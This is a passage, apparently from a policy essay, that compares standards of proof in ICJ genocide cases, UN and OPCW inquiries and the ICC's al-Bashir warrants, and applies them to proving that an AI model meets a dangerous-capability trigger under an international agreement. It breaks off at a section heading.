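Croatia lost by 15 votes to 2. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed many Croats in Vukovar and elsewhere, and that these killings were among the acts the Convention covers. But it found that the forces aimed to drive Croats out of territory they wanted for a Serb state. The Court reasoned that if they had intended to destroy the Croats there, they would have used their opportunities to kill more systematically. Even Croatia's figure of 12,500 deaths was small compared with the population under attack.

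After the two Balkan cases, many lawyers doubted that any state could meet the standard. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published while the judges were deliberating on Myanmar, said that requiring "fully conclusive" evidence, and requiring genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from it, was designed to make findings of genocide rare. The test gives a state that commits terrible crimes an incentive to admit to some of them, because a credible claim that its policy was mass expulsion, which is itself illegal, could serve as a defence to genocide.

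### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The Court ordered interim protection for them in 2020 and heard the main arguments from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, from the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. Myanmar's lawyers argued that the standard was effectively proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courthouse News reported that Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, accepted the Court's established wording and told the judges that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced".

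On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to six, that a state was directly responsible for committing genocide. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Trapp, 2026) describes this as the Court's first such finding.

#### The standard and Judge Charlesworth's objection

In paragraph 80 of *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court affirmed that only fully conclusive evidence can prove genocide, and that the certainty required depends on how serious the allegation is. Judge Hilary Charlesworth, who was in the majority, had invited her colleagues to change their approach. She and Judge Mahmoud Hmoud had already questioned the parties at the hearings. The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal Intent to Destroy* explains that their questions helped make proof a recurring issue there, along with the difference between a state's responsibility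 and an individual's criminal guilt.

In part of her argument, Charlesworth took the strict standard to apply only to genocide. If so, a state could be found responsible for crimes against humanity on weaker evidence than for genocide, even where the same soldiers had killed the same people. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic disagrees. In the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, he argues that the Court has never limited the standard in this way, and that it would apply equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity. *Corfu Channel* supports him, since the grave charge in that case was collusion in laying mines.

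Milanovic considers fully conclusive evidence to be the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt for all practical purposes, so the Court has in effect chosen the criminal standard without naming it. Whether it should have done so is debatable. The criminal standard exists largely to protect individuals from prison, which states do not face. The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to restore their property and to pay compensation where that is not enough. Those remedies resemble the outcome of a civil suit, for which national courts usually require only a balance of probabilities. But a finding of genocide condemns a whole state in a way that an ordinary damages award does not, and governments might be less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction if it made such findings on a balance of probabilities.

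Myanmar had also refused to admit UN investigators, whose reports the Court treated as important evidence. The Court discussed Myanmar's non-co-operation in paragraphs 128 to 131, when deciding how much weight to give the evidence, and dealt with the burden of proof separately, in paragraph 79. This separation is consistent with *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's control of the evidence affected how the United Kingdom could prove its case but did not shift the burden of proof.

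#### From the acts to the intent

The Court first had to establish what had happened. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide based on the judgment and the main dissent, the Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 people killed. It also found that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh and that the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

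The standard made a difference even at this stage. The Gambia had alleged four kinds of act that can amount to genocide, but the Court found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of them, imposing measures to prevent births. The judges also rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

The judges then looked for signs of intent under four headings:

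- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forcible displacement
- the selective targeting of Rohingya people and villages, and the resettlement of other groups on their land
- acts that attacked the foundations of the group, such as sexual violence and the targeting of children
- how systematic and how extensive the violence was

None of these signs is unique to genocide. An army that wanted only to expel a population might also burn its villages, and a discriminatory citizenship law can exist for decades without mass killing. The signs are persuasive in combination, much as Albania's watch on the strait and its later silence together showed that it knew about the mines.

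In paragraphs 438 to 443, the Court clarified the only-reasonable-inference test in a way that mattered for the outcome. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it can exist alongside other intents. A general might want both to clear land for a military base and to destroy the people living on it, so proof that he wanted the land does not show that he lacked genocidal intent. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg 2026) reports that the judges agreed on this point but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

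The clarification narrows what counts as a rival explanation. After the Balkan cases, a state could hope to win by showing that its forces had meant to expel a group. That defence now works only if it is reasonable to think that they meant to expel the group without also meaning to destroy it.

From paragraph 444 onwards, the Court tested other explanations. Myanmar argued that its forces had carried out counter-terrorism operations against the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks took place, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

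Green argues that a counter-terrorism operation against an armed group does not explain why soldiers shot at people fleeing their villages, or why the authorities replaced those villages with security bases and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle there. Green considers that even a policy of expulsion fails to account for all this. The argument is much stronger against counter-terrorism than against expulsion, because a government bent on expulsion would want to build over the villages to stop the Rohingya from returning. Expulsion is a weaker explanation for shooting people who were already fleeing, although terror can also be a means of expulsion.

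| Events | Main rival explanation | Was it reasonable, according to the Court? |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia outside Srebrenica, 1992–95 | Expelling Muslims to create a larger Serb state | Yes |
| Srebrenica, July 1995 | Expelling Muslims from the enclave | No |
| Croatia, from 1991 | Driving out Croats | Yes |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Fighting an armed group; expelling or collectively punishing the Rohingya | No, by nine votes to six |

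### The dissent and the charge of a looser test

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Georg Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the violence, so intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable one.

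Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), written on the day of the judgment, summarises the dissenters' criticism. They argued that the majority repeated the tests from the Bosnian and Croatian cases but departed from them in practice. In their view, the majority read the Convention's idea of "destruction" somewhat more flexibly and, above all, took a substantially more flexible approach to evidence. The dissenters thought that even if everything the UN investigators had reported was true, it would not conclusively establish genocidal intent.

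So more evidence of the same kind would not have changed the dissenters' minds. They and the majority disagreed about how likely it was that an army which had done these things had meant only to expel or punish. If one judge puts that probability at 3% and another at 20%, both can sincerely apply the same test, but only the first will call the alternative unreasonable. Because the Court attaches no number to "reasonable", a reader cannot tell whether the majority lowered the threshold or found the evidence stronger.

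In the first part of his longer analysis, Milanovic concludes that the Court kept both the high standard of proof and the strict inference test, and did not redefine genocidal intent, although he sees "a bit of interpretative loosening". He finds the overall assessment of evidence substantially more flexible than before, and sees some validity in the dissent's charge as a description of what happened. He treats whether the Court should have done this as a separate question, and considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, without committing himself to the same result. He thinks the judges' prior convictions inevitably influenced both sides.

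The evidence available to the Court partly explains the change. In the Balkan cases, the judges could rely on a criminal tribunal's verdicts and had good reason to remain consistent with them. No such verdicts existed for Myanmar, so the Court relied mainly on UN investigators and had to decide for itself what their findings showed about intent. Milanovic leaves open whether the same approach would have changed the results for Bosnia and Croatia. He also notes that the dissenters include the judges who had sat on those cases. They were well placed to recognise a departure, but they also had their own earlier judgments to defend.

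Critics outside the Court share this concern. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and other crimes against humanity, and may not strengthen the Convention's protections. The risk is real, because the earlier cases depended on that distinction. However, a test that no evidence could satisfy would also weaken the Convention. The majority's rejection of the claims about births and incitement suggests that it did not abandon the strict standard altogether, but does not show that it applied the standard strictly to intent.

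Klamberg proposes that courts assess a rival explanation in two steps, asking first whether the evidence supports it and then whether it excludes genocidal intent. The two groups of judges might still have disagreed under this method, but they would have had to identify which step they disagreed about.

### What an AI trigger finding would need

Investigators also have to infer a model's capability from its conduct. Suppose an agreement has a trigger for models that can carry out a certain class of cyberattack without human help, and a model completes eight out of ten test tasks. The natural inference is that it has the capability. But it could also have succeeded through luck or contamination, which means that the test questions or their solutions were in its training data, so it may be repeating those answers.

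Statistics can deal with luck. Assume that a model without the capability would complete each task with a probability of 20%, and that the tasks are independent. The probability that it completes at least eight of the ten is

45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 13,000. No one could reasonably attribute the result to luck, provided that the evaluators report all their attempts. If they gave the test to 100 incapable models and reported only the best score, the chance of seeing at least one such result would rise to about 0.8%. The 20% is also an assumption, and an accused developer would dispute it.

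Repeating the same test does not rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised eight solutions can reproduce them every time. Evaluators can search the training data for the tasks, but the developer holds that data. They can also write new tasks after training has ended and keep them secret, and for this they need access only to the model. The new tasks would also have to differ in substance from published ones, or the model could succeed by adapting a memorised solution.

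Contamination and capability can coexist, just as a wish to expel a group can coexist with an intent to destroy it. Suppose a model passes 85 out of 100 tasks, and the developer shows that 30 of the 100 had leaked into its training data. Even if the model passed all 30, it must have passed at least 55 of the other 70, or 79%, so contamination occurred but doesn't explain the result. An AI tribunal could use Klamberg's two steps here, first requiring some evidence of contamination before treating it as a serious rival explanation, and then checking whether the score on the unaffected tasks is still high enough for the trigger.

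A tribunal that dismissed rival explanations one at a time could make a finding on weaker evidence than it realised. Suppose there is a 4% chance that contamination explains the whole result, a 4% chance that the marking was faulty and a 4% chance that a human operator secretly helped. The tribunal might dismiss each as too unlikely to be reasonable. But if no two of them can be true together, the probability that the model has the capability is at most 88%, which is below the 90 to 95% that commentators usually associate with the criminal standard. An agreement that adopted the Court's test should therefore require the decision-maker to consider the remaining doubts together.

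Fully conclusive evidence of a present capability seems achievable with full access to the model. It may be easier to obtain than proof of genocidal intent, because evaluators can give a model new tasks as often as they like, while no one can rerun the events of 2017 with one condition changed. The standard would be much harder to meet for a capability that a model is only expected to gain with further training, because a forecast always leaves a reasonable possibility that progress will slow.

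Lack of access is the greater obstacle. A government that cannot test a foreign model may know only that its developer has bought many chips and that unusually skilful cyberattacks have begun. Human hackers or a different model could have carried out the attacks. Under *Corfu Channel*, the government could rely on this circumstantial evidence, but it could not win while either of those explanations remained reasonable. The accused state could keep them reasonable by refusing a test. Refusal would be an attractive strategy if the tribunal were as reluctant to order disclosure as the Court was in 2007. An agreement that demanded fully conclusive evidence would therefore also need a power to compel testing, or a rule on what follows from a refusal.

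The drafters could also change what the accuser must prove. Britain succeeded against Albania by proving that Albania knew of the mines, and Bosnia succeeded against Serbia by proving that Serbia was aware of a serious risk of genocide. A trigger could similarly apply when a developer's own tests show a serious risk that a model has a dangerous capability. The accuser might then meet even the strictest standard without proving the capability, but the parties would have to agree in advance on how large a risk counts as serious.

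## UN and chemical weapons inquiries: reasonable grounds to believe

International inquiries often investigate governments that refuse to let them in. Most inquiries report that something happened if there are reasonable grounds to believe it, which requires much less proof than the ICJ demands in a genocide case. UN commissions use this standard when they investigate atrocities. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, have used it to decide who carried out gas attacks in Syria.

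### A standard that investigators choose for themselves

The mandate that a UN body gives an inquiry usually specifies the events, territory and period to investigate, but seldom a standard of proof. In its 2015 guidance, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, the UN human rights office expects each commission to choose a standard and explain it in its report. The wording varies a good deal, but most commissions have chosen reasonable grounds to believe or the closely related "reasonable suspicion", and a few have preferred the balance of probabilities.

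| Inquiry | Subject of the finding | What the evidence had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Darfur (2004) | Individual perpetrators | Tend to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo (2008) | Incidents | Tend to show that the incident happened |
| Israeli attack on a Gaza aid flotilla (2010) | Disputed facts generally | Leave every member feeling "sure of their conclusions" |
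| Libya (2011) | Violations of human rights | Show that a violation was more likely than not |
| North Korea (2013) | Incidents and patterns of conduct | Give an "ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe that they occurred |

The Darfur commission was identifying suspects for a prosecutor, so it made sense to ask only whether suspicion was reasonable. The flotilla mission's wording is harder to classify. The guidance treats it as a balance of probabilities, but people who feel sure of something usually consider it far more than 50% likely.

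The guidance's main reason for not using the criminal standard is that commissions do not establish guilt as courts do. Unlike courts, they also cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and governments have barred some of them from the country under investigation. Barred commissions have interviewed refugees in neighbouring states, invited witnesses abroad and relied more heavily on public statements.

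According to the United Nations guidance, the choice of standard may also depend on what information a commission can obtain. A government that shuts investigators out may therefore lead them to adopt a lower standard, which the remaining evidence can satisfy. At the ICJ, by contrast, missing evidence tends to help the accused state.

Even under a lower standard, investigators should aim to confirm each piece of information through two other independent and reliable sources, though one may be enough if the original source is reliable and first-hand. The additional source can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that match an account of torture. Survivors of sexual violence often have no medical record or other witness, so investigators may check whether the account fits what they know about the place and the alleged attackers, and whether similar incidents occurred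 elsewhere. This corroboration is weaker because a false account can also fit a well-known pattern.

### The Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in March 2017, five months before the worst violence against the Rohingya. Myanmar never let the Mission's three experts or their staff into the country, so they interviewed refugees in Bangladesh and other countries. Their main report, published in 2018, drew on 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses. The Mission chose some interviewees for what they were likely to know and others at random, which made it harder for anyone to steer it towards a prepared story.

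The Mission adopted the prudent-person version of the standard and looked for first-hand accounts that were consistent with other information. Satellite images were especially useful because neither the refugees nor the army could influence them. They showed that 392 villages, about 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, had been damaged or destroyed, a figure the ICJ later used. The images also showed that the destruction was mostly confined to Rohingya areas, as refugees had described. But they could not show who had lit the fires, so the Mission still needed witnesses to answer Myanmar officials' claim that the Rohingya had burned their own houses.

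The Mission concluded in 2018 that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present". It found enough information to justify investigating and prosecuting senior generals. It named the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other officers, but left their guilt for a competent court to decide. In 2019 it added that the Rohingya still in Myanmar faced a serious risk of genocide.

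The inquiry's standard of proof suited its recommendation of a criminal investigation, since a prosecutor needs far less evidence to open an investigation than to win a conviction. The International Criminal Court uses nearly the same wording in its standard for arrest warrants. However, politicians and journalists may repeat a conclusion reached on this standard as though it were a verdict.

Myanmar set up its own commission of enquiry in 2018, which reported evidence of war crimes but not of genocide. Anyone choosing between the two conclusions had to look at who appointed the investigators and how they checked their evidence.

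### Douma: from samples to a helicopter

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, 43 people died in a gas attack on the Syrian city of Douma, near Damascus. An OPCW inquiry concluded in March 2019 that a chemical attack had taken place, but it had no mandate to assign blame, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* explains. That task fell to the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team. Member states had decided to create it in 2018, after Russia vetoed extending a joint UN–OPCW body that did the same work.

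The Team could not compel anyone to provide evidence. Syria denied it access to the sites, although the chemical weapons treaty and a Security Council resolution obliged Syria to cooperate. For its report on Douma (OPCW, 2023), the Team therefore started from the earlier inquiry's material and added its own interviews and technical studies. It assessed 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files.

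To attribute the attack, the Team had to answer several questions, and someone who doubted the official account could challenge each answer.

| Question | Main evidence | Alternative considered |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone release chlorine? | Laboratory analysis of samples | Someone staged the scene |
| Did the gas kill the victims? | Symptoms, images, models of how the gas spread | They died in some other way |
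| Did the gas cylinders fall from the air? | Damage to roofs and cylinders, drop trials, computer simulations | They arrived by another means |
| Who dropped them? | Witnesses, military activity, earlier use of similar cylinders | Opposition groups had such cylinders |

Chlorine gas disperses soon after its release, so chemists look for compounds it forms with materials such as wood. These traces need careful interpretation because household bleach and other products also contain chlorine. The Team used the chemical data to confirm what the gas was and to test suggestions that someone had staged the attack.

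It examined two buildings. At the first, a cylinder hit the rooftop floor without fully penetrating it, then ruptured and quickly filled the building with highly concentrated gas. All 43 victims died there. At the second, a cylinder broke through the roof into an empty apartment but ruptured only partly. The gas escaped slowly and had mild effects on the first people to arrive.

The hardest question was whether both cylinders had fallen from a helicopter. Sceptics doubted that a drop from the air could explain the damage and the cylinders' final positions. The Team commissioned specialists to drop cylinders in trials, simulate possible trajectories by computer and compare the results with the damage. It also considered other ways of delivering the cylinders.

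Most of the case against the air force depended on whether the cylinders had fallen from the air. The opposition groups in Douma had no aircraft, so an air drop would have left few suspects. If someone had carried the cylinders into the buildings, the case would have failed, however strong the chemical evidence was.

The Team concluded that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter of the Syrian air force dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 that evening. It also concluded that the helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and was operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit. The Team pursued the scenarios that Syria and other states suggested, but found no concrete information to support them.

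The Team based this conclusion on all the evidence "as a whole", which avoids the problem of a claim that meets the standard on each element but not overall. But it said only that it had reasonable grounds for the conclusion, which an investigator could say whether they were 60% or 99% sure. The volume of evidence suggests that the Team's confidence was well above the minimum, but the Team had no way to express this under the standard.

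### Objections, and Syria's loss of its vote

Syria denied ever using poison gas. When the Team attributed a 2018 attack on the town of Saraqib to the Syrian air force, the foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. It also said that the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, had staged the Douma attack.

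The first Russian objection would have made attribution nearly impossible, because Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The Team got its authority from the OPCW's conference of member states, which has a duty under the treaty to review compliance. Russia also had an interest in the result. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Western Countries Pledge to 'Hold Accountable' Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria* reports that the Team had credible information, confirmed by several sources, that Russian forces were at the same location as the Syrian unit.

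The staging claim needed a technical answer, partly because the OPCW had not published an engineering assessment by one of its own inspectors, Ian Henderson. In the assessment, which leaked in May 2019, Henderson concluded that it was more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. The OPCW explained that the assessment concerned attribution, which was outside the earlier inquiry's mandate, and that it had passed the document to the Team. This was a defensible reason for leaving it out, but critics could now accuse the organisation of suppressing dissent. The Team's trials and simulations addressed the substance of Henderson's assessment nearly four years after the leak.

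The Team cannot formally find that a state has violated the treaty. Member states decide that, and in Syria's case they did so in stages. In its first report, in April 2020, the Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, almost two years before the Douma report, member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

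A finding on reasonable grounds thus led indirectly to a serious penalty. The treaty allows member states to suspend a member's rights when it fails to take requested corrective steps. Member states could therefore rely partly on Syria's failure to act, which was much easier to prove than who had flown a helicopter in 2017.

The OPCW (2026) published the Team's fifth and latest report in January. It concerns a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which injured 35 named people and affected dozens more. Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the investigators "full and unfettered access", according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. The OPCW called this the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the Team's investigations. The Team still did not adopt a higher standard, and EEAS's *Syria*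 (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the finding against the air force as again resting on reasonable grounds to believe.

The OPCW (2026) corrected that report in March, adding a note to a table of cylinder markings to say that industrial gas cylinders have many uses. The correction was minor, but it was public and identified the exact change.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts six attacks that the Team has attributed to Assad's forces. In its fourth report, in 2024, the Team also attributed a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to Islamic State. SNHR reports the recovery of aerial bombs compatible with those used in documented attacks. This supports some of the attributions, although a compatible type of bomb is much weaker evidence than a match to a particular attack.

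### When the Myanmar findings reached the ICJ

In January 2026, Myanmar argued that the ICJ should disregard the Mission's conclusions. Its lawyers said that "no reliance can be placed" on the findings because the Mission had applied a lower standard of proof than the Court. They added that a report does not deserve weight simply because the UN produced it, and that judges should examine its sources, method, quality and access to evidence.

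The second argument is sound and close to what the Court had said in earlier cases, such as its 2007 genocide judgment, where it considered the source of evidence, how it was produced and what kind of evidence it was. The first argument goes too far. As Opinio Juris points out, the Court is bound by its own standard, not the Mission's. A satellite image is no less accurate because the people who commissioned it needed only reasonable grounds for their findings. Myanmar's point applies to the Mission's conclusions, however, because a judge who reads only that there were reasonable grounds cannot tell how far the evidence exceeded that standard.

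The International Court of Justice broadly made this distinction. Marko Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, reports that the Court saw the Mission's lower standard as a reason for some caution, but found its methods rigorous and considered its reports more credible on the whole than similar sources it had relied on in earlier cases. The Court also assessed the Mission's account for itself, devoting 39 paragraphs of its judgment to the events in just three places, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, before considering others.

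The Court gave considerable weight to a second body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which the Human Rights Council established in 2018 to collect evidence and prepare files for criminal trials. The Mechanism works to the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since it does not convict anyone, the higher standard in practice largely affects how it gathers and preserves evidence, which must withstand challenges from defence lawyers.

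| | Fact-Finding Mission | Investigative Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Establish facts and report publicly | Prepare evidence for courts |
| Standard | Reasonable grounds to believe | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Treatment by the ICJ in 2026 | Some caution, but method found rigorous | Considerable weight |

The Mechanism also gave its material to both sides. It says The Gambia and Myanmar each received nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes of meetings with two military defectors and a sworn statement by the Mechanism's head. One report covered the weapons of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, the armed group that Myanmar said it had been fighting. Myanmar might use that evidence, and sharing it made it harder to dismiss the Mechanism as working for the prosecution.

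This was still a small part of the collection. The Mechanism shared information only with its providers' consent and after checking that sharing it would endanger no one, and it removed identifying details where necessary. CNI Myanmar's *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026) reports that Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that if a body created to collect evidence for courts could supply so few statements, the earlier and less formal ones deserved little trust. Opinio Juris replies that accepting this argument would reward obstruction, because Myanmar had kept investigators out and witnesses had reason to fear being identified. Staker had a fair point that a party cannot test evidence it cannot see, but that is a reason to give a particular statement less weight rather than to discard everything the Mission found.

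Careful methods persuaded a majority of the judges to rule against Myanmar. Its government called the judgment unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

### Could an expert panel make a trigger finding?

An AI agreement could give a panel of technical experts a role like the OPCW Team's. The panel would report whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that a model met the trigger, and governments would decide what followed. This standard seems well suited to demanding access to a model. If the panel found reasonable grounds, the developer might have 14 days to submit the model for testing, with further training paused in the meantime. Refusing would itself breach the agreement, so governments could respond to the refusal without first proving what the model could do, much as OPCW members responded to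 Syria.

Using the same standard for a long halt is riskier, and the case for it depends on corroboration. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a developer has such a model at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), and an engineer at the company then reports that it does. If such a report is six times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. Each further independent source of equal strength multiplies the odds by six.

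| Independent sources | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Two | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Three | 216 to 9 | 96% |

The engineer's report alone would justify a halt under the error-cost rule if a missed trigger were more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong halt. Two sources would justify a halt even if a wrong halt were up to four times as bad as a missed trigger. Three sources, the usual aim under the UN guidance, would on these figures satisfy most versions of the criminal standard. The factor of six is an assumption, and real sources vary in strength. But a panel that insisted on corroboration would often have much better evidence than "reasonable grounds" suggests.

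The calculation fails if the sources are not independent. If the second and third people only heard the story from the engineer, the probability stays at 40%. Human rights reporting has this familiar weakness, since a UN report and a charity's report may rest on the same interviews. Technical evidence can have it too. Three laboratories might test a model separately but use the same published tasks, so leaked answers would mislead all of them. Better corroboration would combine sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, such as a whistleblower's account, records of computation and new tests the panel wrote itself.

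The panel would also need to disclose enough for others to check its reasoning. It should state how confident it is, not only that the standard has been met, and explain why it rejected each serious alternative. Its report should include dissenting technical assessments and reply to them. If the OPCW had published the Henderson assessment and answered it at once, it could have weakened the argument that critics drew from the leak.

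Publishing everything would sometimes be dangerous, because a detailed test of a model's ability to help build a biological weapon could help someone build one. The panel could follow the Mechanism's example and give the accused state and the other parties the same protected file, while publishing a version that marks every redaction. The accused developer should see the test results and have a chance to reproduce them. Some whistleblowers would have to remain anonymous, and the panel should give their accounts less weight unless other evidence supports them.

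Delay may be a bigger problem than the standard of proof. The Team's report on Douma came almost five years after the attack, and the one on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after. A developer can train and copy a model in far less time. An AI panel would therefore need testing laboratories, secure access arrangements and rules for resolving conflicting results before the first allegation.

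## The Al Bashir warrants: rising thresholds at the International Criminal Court

Reasonable grounds to believe something may justify an investigation without justifying a penalty. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, applies this idea. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, requires stronger evidence from the Prosecutor at each step, because each step has graver consequences for the accused. In 2009 two ICC judges mistakenly applied the test for the last step to an earlier one, and the ICC took 16 months to correct the error.

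### Four thresholds

| Step | Articles | Standard of proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 15 and 53 | A reasonable basis to believe that someone has committed a crime the ICC can try | The Prosecutor may collect evidence, question people and seek help from states |
| Issue an arrest warrant | 58 | Reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed such a crime | States may arrest the suspect and the ICC may detain them |
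| Send charges to trial | 61 | Substantial grounds to believe that the person committed each crime charged | The accused stands trial |
| Convict | 66 | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | The judges may impose a sentence |

At the first step, the Prosecutor must investigate unless there is no reasonable basis to do so. A Prosecutor who acts without a request from a state or the UN Security Council also needs the judges' permission.

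An arrest must be supported by evidence and must also appear necessary to bring the suspect to trial, protect the investigation or stop further crimes.

Pre-trial judges hold a hearing to decide whether to confirm the charges. The Prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries without calling witnesses, and the suspect may challenge the evidence and present more. The judges can confirm a charge, reject it, or adjourn and ask the Prosecutor to consider finding more evidence. If they reject a charge, the arrest warrant lapses for that charge, but the Prosecutor may ask again for confirmation with additional evidence.

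### The genocide charge against Omar al-Bashir

In July 2008 the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requested an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over the war in Darfur. Government forces and allied militias were fighting rebels and attacking villages inhabited mainly by the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa ethnic groups. In the *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2009), three pre-trial judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he was responsible for war crimes and crimes against humanity. They issued the ICC's first warrant for a sitting head of state but refused, by two to one, to include genocide.

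The Prosecutor had no direct evidence of an intent to destroy the three groups and asked the judges to infer it from nine factors, including attempts to conceal crimes, official statements and the scale of the violence. According to the International Criminal Court (2009), al-Bashir had allegedly told officials that he wanted no villages or prisoners, "only scorched earth". The majority thought such statements were at best evidence of his responsibility for other crimes. A government that had committed war crimes but not genocide might also try to conceal its crimes.

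The majority found other evidence against genocide. In most attacks, the large majority of villagers were neither killed nor injured, even though the attackers had surrounded the village or arrived in large numbers. Government forces did not try to stop people from escaping to refugee camps in Chad. These are good reasons for doubt, and the International Court of Justice later relied on a similar argument about missed opportunities to kill when it rejected Croatia's claim. At a trial, these doubts might well have led to an acquittal.

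But the judges were deciding only whether to add a genocide charge to a warrant. The majority refused because genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions" that the evidence allowed. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented because she thought that, at this stage, an inference of genocidal intent had to be reasonable but did not have to be the only reasonable one.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

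The majority took its test from the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which could convict someone on circumstantial evidence only if guilt was the only reasonable conclusion. That test applies proof beyond reasonable doubt to circumstantial evidence, since any reasonable conclusion consistent with innocence leaves a reasonable doubt. As Ušacka pointed out, most of the tribunals' published decisions came from trials and appeals, so their standard did not fit an application for a warrant.

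The majority made the mistake between paragraphs 158 and 159 of the 2009 decision. In paragraph 158, it required that the only reasonable conclusion be "the existence of reasonable grounds to believe" in genocidal intent. Taken literally, this is harmless, because the judges need only be sure that the evidence reaches the lower threshold. In paragraph 159, the majority began with "As a result" but stated a different rule, under which the judges must reject the charge unless genocidal intent *itself* is the only reasonable conclusion.

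A doctor can be certain that a patient's symptoms justify a scan without being certain that the patient has a tumour. Paragraph 158 requires the first kind of certainty, and paragraph 159 requires the second.

The Prosecutor had contributed to the confusion, because his application described genocidal intent as the only available inference and explained only in a footnote that the lower standard applied to a warrant. The majority acknowledged the footnote but adopted the stricter test. It also relied on the principle that doubt should favour the accused, and on the European Court of Human Rights' standard of "reasonable suspicion" for an arrest.

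On 3 February 2010, five appeal judges unanimously reversed the refusal in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor*. They held that the majority had in effect required the Prosecutor to "eliminate any reasonable doubt", which he had to do only at trial. They also interpreted the European standard differently, as requiring only that an objective observer would think the person *may* have committed the offence. The Prosecutor could still submit more evidence before the trial.

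The appeal judges sent the question of whether the evidence justified the charge back to the pre-trial judges, who answered it in the International Criminal Court's *Second Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2010). On 12 July, a partly new panel found reasonable grounds to believe that al-Bashir had acted with genocidal intent, and the ICC issued a second warrant, for genocide. The Coalition for the ICC, in *Omar al-Bashir*, describes the genocide charges as the ICC's first.

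The second panel relied on the first majority's wording instead of weighing the evidence again. It reasoned that the majority, by calling genocidal intent "not the only reasonable conclusion", had implied that it was one reasonable conclusion. That reading is natural but doesn't strictly follow, because a conclusion that is not the only reasonable one may not be reasonable at all. Judge Sylvia Steiner, who had been in the 2009 majority, sat on the new panel and accepted the reading. Ušacka was still the only judge who had published a full assessment of the evidence on intent under the correct standard.

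### Gbagbo and Duterte: passing one step at a time

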